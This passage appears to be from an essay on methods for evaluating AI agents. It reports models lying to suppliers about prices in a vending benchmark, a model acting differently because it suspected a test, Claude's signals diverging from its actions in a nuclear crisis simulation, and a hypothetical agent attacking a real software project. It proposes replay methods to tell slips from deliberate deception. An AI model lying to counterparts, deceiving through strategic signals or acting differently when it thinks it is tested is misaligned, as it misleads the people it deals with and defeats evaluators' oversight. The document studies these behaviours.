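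The first condition is less convincing on its own. In another run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its own supplier without success. Grok 4.7 similarly asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that its wholesaler charged $2.45. These were probably lies, and the competing supplier did match Opus 5.5's false quote. But a model could also confuse the price it asked for with the price it got, even with the correct figure earlier in its log. An evaluator could stop the simulation just before the email and ask a copy of the model what its supplier charges. If the copy answers $1.35, the model had the right figure available and very likely chose not to use it.

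A model that suspects it is being tested can also give up money. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' solo runs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It suspected that its trading partners were fake and that a supplier's closure was a trap. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and ranked 12th.

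Suppliers in this benchmark sometimes cheat or go out of business, so small orders are a reasonable precaution. Fable 5.2's caution may therefore have been partly sound, partly a misunderstanding of how large the risk was, and partly a reaction to being tested. If an evaluator provided a supplier that had delivered on time for months, an agent worried about fraud should order more, but one that thinks the whole market is a trap might not. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model in a real shop, where suspicion of a test would only lose money.

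### Threats and accidents in a nuclear crisis

A crisis simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, published in February 2026, is unusual because it creates slips on purpose. In most business logs, nobody can be certain that an odd action was a slip. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal.

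Claude's actions usually matched its signals while the stakes were low, but it tended to go further than it had signaled as the crisis grew more serious. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in games with no deadline but escalated sharply when a deadline approached. Gemini was harder to predict.

Claude's record looks like a reputation strategy. An agent that wants its bluffs to work should tell the truth while little is at stake, then deceive when deception is worth the most. The borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment did much the same, repaying early loans and defaulting on late ones. But Claude may have had no such plan. Perhaps it meant what it signaled each time and then reacted more strongly than it had expected, or perhaps it judged that a dangerous situation called for harsher measures whatever it had said before. The stakes usually rise as a crisis goes on, so their effect is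 hard to separate from that of a long history. Starting some games at high tension, with no earlier signals, would help because a model that builds trust in order to exploit it would not yet have any.

Payne's simulation also sometimes carried out a more severe action than the model had chosen. Because the opponent saw the action but wasn't told this was an accident, it couldn't tell an accident from a broken promise.

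How the opponent should interpret it depends on the other side's record. Suppose a state signals restraint and then launches a severe attack. Accidents turn a restrained action into a severe one 10% of the time. If the state deliberately breaks such signals 5% of the time, the chance that this attack was an accident is

(0.95 × 0.10)/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 66%.

If it breaks them 30% of the time, the chance is only about 19%. So an opponent that forgives one surprise attack and retaliates for another may be following a consistent policy, if it forgives the state with the more honest record. Retaliating after an accident isn't necessarily an error either. If the two sides can't tell accidents from cheating, an agent may have to carry out a threat against an innocent party, as in Green and Porter's cartel.

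The simulation records both the chosen action and the one carried out, so the evaluator knows more than the players and can check whether models respond differently to accidents by states with good and bad records. Ordinary logs don't allow this check. With only twenty-one games, there may be too few accidents that followed a signal of restraint from a state with a good record to compare with the rest.

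### Replaying an episode with one fact changed

An evaluator can learn more from a single strange episode by rerunning it from just before the action that set the agent back. Many runs continue from the original log, and many others continue from a copy with one fact changed. If the action is rare in the runs from the original log, it was probably a slip. If it is common there but disappears when the fact changes, the agent was responding to that fact or to something it implied.

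Replaying the game from Sol's $2.15 agreement would give every run the same starting point. Even in a hundred new arena games, a similar agreement might never come up again, and the prices, messages and rivalries would differ from game to game. In the replays, the evaluator could change only what the competitors charge, or only how many days of the year are left, and could also create situations that never arose in the original game.

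Replays can also test whether an agent caused harm because it had a fact wrong. Suppose an agent in a security exercise attacks a real software project. A natural explanation is that it thought the project was part of the exercise. An evaluator could replay the episode and tell the agent that the project belongs to a real person who has nothing to do with the exercise.

If a factual misunderstanding caused the attack, correcting it should make attacks less common. If the attack rate doesn't fall, the agent may care more about completing the task than about the harm. Or it may not believe the correction, much as Fable 5.2 doubted that its suppliers were real. A comprehension check on a separate copy of the agent could reveal this disbelief.

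The starting point of a replay also matters, because an agent may follow a plan already in its log just to stay consistent. Comparing replays from before and after the agent first considered the action would show how much the plan contributed to the action.
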